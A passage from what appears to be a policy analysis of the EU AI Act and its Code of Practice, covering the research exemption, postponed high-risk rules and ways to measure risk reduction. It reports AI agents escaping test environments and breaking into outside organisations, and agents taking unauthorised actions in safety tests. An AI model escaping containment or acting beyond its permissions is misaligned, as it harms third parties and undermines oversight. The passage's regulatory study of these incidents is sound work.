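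The Office has so few staff that it has to choose its cases. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Dagens PS, warned it not to devote all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control just because they make headlines. Her concern about fundamental rights is fair, but other regulators already deal with privacy and discrimination, while the Office is the only authority in Europe that supervises models for severe risks.

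In the same report, the European politician Michael McNamara raised a different concern, that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commerce. A fine would show that the rules have force, but it could also start a trade dispute that discourages smaller countries from copying them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest case so far is the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. OpenAI had not put that model on the market, so it is uncertain whether the AI Act applied to it.

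Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption makes sense because researchers need to try things out without filing reports, but that reason is much weaker for a very large model that can attack outside companies during a test.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase in a narrower sense than usual, to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, so this exclusion probably doesn't settle whether an agent loose on the internet is exempt.

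Lawyers and researchers read the exemption differently. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and that the duty to report serious incidents depends on market access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the exemption ends once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the duties on systemic risk apply throughout that life.

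The readings would matter a great deal to Halden if an H2 agent escaped.

| When the agent escapes | Market-access reading | Apollo Research's reading | Commission's whole-life reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden is still testing H2 and plans to sell it in Europe | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Halden's staff already use H2 in their own work, before any sale | Exempt | Arguably covered | Covered if Halden will sell H2 in Europe, or if this use counts as placing it on the market |
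| H2 is on sale in Europe | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. A recital to the Act excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential for serving customers and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps with a company's research might therefore fall outside the Act, though that could change if an agent built on it broke into someone else's computers.

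The Commission's best argument is the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But Article 2(8) explicitly exempts activity before release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read them as requiring a provider to be able to show, when it releases a model, that it controlled the risks of developing it. Under that reading, the Act would not apply to a dangerous model that is never released.

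The AI Office is already asking OpenAI how it contains models under test, so it is acting on a broad reading, which a court could still reject. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The Code is clearer than the statute on this point. Signatories such as OpenAI promise to control risks during development and internal use, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But if Article 55 doesn't apply to a test, a signatory can break these promises without breaking the law, although the Office might then trust it less about the models it does sell.

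A legislature elsewhere could avoid the problem by basing developers' duties on a model's training or capabilities instead of its sale. California's law partly does this by covering developers that have only started training a large model. A country that copied the EU's exemption word for word would face the same dispute.

### The postponed high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the rules on most high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Risk without borders*, published by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano while the law was still a proposal, called it a narrowing of scope that could damage the EU's reputation. The delay also left companies unsure which legal duties to prepare for.

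The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which the Code covers, or the Commission's powers to enforce them. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says that the Omnibus mainly moved deadlines and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. Missing technical standards led to the delay, but they are no obstacle for the rules on general-purpose models, which already have a code of practice.

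The Omnibus is hard to describe as a general retreat, because it also added a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

The critics are right, though, that the delay affects countries that borrowed from the AI Act. Most of them borrowed its high-risk category, which the EU has postponed, while the EU is enforcing a part of the Act that hardly any country has copied. A legislator in Brazil who wants to know how the high-risk rules work for hospitals will have to wait until 2028 for the first evidence.

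### Could other countries import the Act's defects?

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) accept that the AI Act will probably spread but argue that this could harm the values it is meant to protect. The Act follows EU product safety law, which measures risk by multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity. Violations of fundamental rights often don't fit this formula, because some can't be sensibly quantified and others build up from many acts that each do little harm. Countries that copy the Act would also adopt this weakness, and the Act's wide adoption could make it harder for the EU to correct the problem later by treaty.

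The argument applies to some of the Code's risks more than others. An attack on a power station fits the formula reasonably well, because Halden can at least estimate the chance of an attack and the damage. Manipulation is harder to fit, because if H2 nudged ten million people slightly towards a false belief, the harm to each might be close to nothing, and nobody knows how severe to rate the total harm. A company working through the Code's list of risks could easily spend most of its effort on those it can quantify.

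Almada and Radu also object that providers decide for themselves what abstract legal requirements mean in practice. This objection fully applies to the Code, because companies choose their own thresholds. Almada and Radu's complaint about private standards bodies is less relevant for now, because independent experts wrote the Code in a fairly open process. It will matter more if a harmonised standard replaces the Code.

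Copying the Code into national law also ties a country to one version of it. If Korea had put the 2025 Code into a statute, a better European version in 2028 would have no effect on Korean law until the National Assembly amended the statute. Guidelines that refer to whichever version of the Code is in force would be less likely to become outdated.

### Quality as a condition of influence

Real Instituto Elcano claims that foreign governments will treat the AI Act as a model only if it deals adequately with the most serious risks, so it checks the Act against nine kinds of malicious use. The Act covers only state surveillance extensively. It partially covers four others, including cyber offence and disinformation. It does not directly cover the remaining four, which are biological and chemical weapons, AI that someone deliberately sets loose, autonomous weapons and concentration of power.

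Many of the AI Act's gaps are deliberate, because other European laws already deal with fraud, cyberattacks and online platforms. A foreign government that copied only the AI Act would not get the protections those other laws provide.

The Code fills some of these gaps through its four specified risks, and its measures on loss of control would help even against an AI that someone released on purpose. Elcano tested the Act's own provisions, and the Code supplies the detail for many of the generic duties it found there. The Code is also easier to separate from EU law than the rest of the Act, since it describes what a developer does with a model before other laws apply. It does nothing about military AI, which the Act excludes, and little about ordinary fraud or abusive images.

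Elcano's general claim seems too strong. Brazil's legislators drafted a bill with high-risk rules in 2023, before the EU had finished its own, so they can't have waited for proof of quality. Quality may matter more when a parliament votes, and the Brazilian bill is still in committee. Elcano also expects governments to look at whether the rules prevent harm and whether they hold back industry. It advises the EU to present the Act as the basis for a conversation, not as a finished blueprint. That would suit the Code too, because its drafters expected to revise it.

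### Has the Code lowered risk?

Nobody has published evidence that the Code has changed how companies test or release their models. Companies already tested models and limited risky releases before the Code, and the reports that might show a change are confidential.

The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence against the Code, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it. The AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the Code. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that it had wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. Escapes also happen outside companies. Wright reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests.

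Counting disasters won't settle the question soon, because there are too few of them. Suppose severe incidents happen four times a year on average and the Code halves the rate. If they occur independently, the chance of seeing two or fewer in a year even if the Code had no effect is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 24%

so a single good year would prove very little. Over four years, the chance of seeing eight or fewer incidents instead of the expected 16 would be about 2%. That would be fairly convincing, but by then the models would be entirely different.

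A better test would use things that happen often enough to measure.

| Measure | Sign of success | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes per 1,000 test runs | The rate falls for models of similar ability | Companies might choose easier tests |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | Outside testers succeed less often | The testers might have less time or skill |
| Time before the AI Office learns of an incident | The delay gets shorter | Companies might report only the simple cases |
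| Releases changed after an outside evaluation | Evaluators find problems that the company missed | The company might have found them later anyway |
| Staff time and launch delays | Costs stay small compared with the risks avoided | Other laws might cause some of the work |

The British result is more useful than a count alone because it includes the number of runs. Its 95% confidence interval is still wide, from about 4% to 14%, so an institute would need several hundred runs to detect a moderate improvement.

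A rise in incident reports should be interpreted with particular care, because it can mean that companies are hiding less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since begun requiring them, and two more states will in January 2027, so researchers will be able to check whether the same incident appears in several reporting systems. The Commission has published a standard reporting form, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that should make European reports easier to compare.

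The test also needs a comparison group. Companies that refused to sign are a poor one because they must also obey Article 55. Comparing practices that vary among signatories would be more informative. If evaluators who had 20 days with a model regularly found dangers that others missed in five, that would be good evidence for the Code's rule on testing time, and a government could adopt that rule without the rest of the chapter.

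For a country outside the EU, the most useful comparison is between the version of a model sold there and the version sold in Europe. Specialists got past H2's safeguards in 8 of 200 attempts before its European release. If an institute in Lorvia made the same 200 attempts on the version sold there and succeeded 40 times, Lorvians would know that Halden had kept its better safeguards for Europe.
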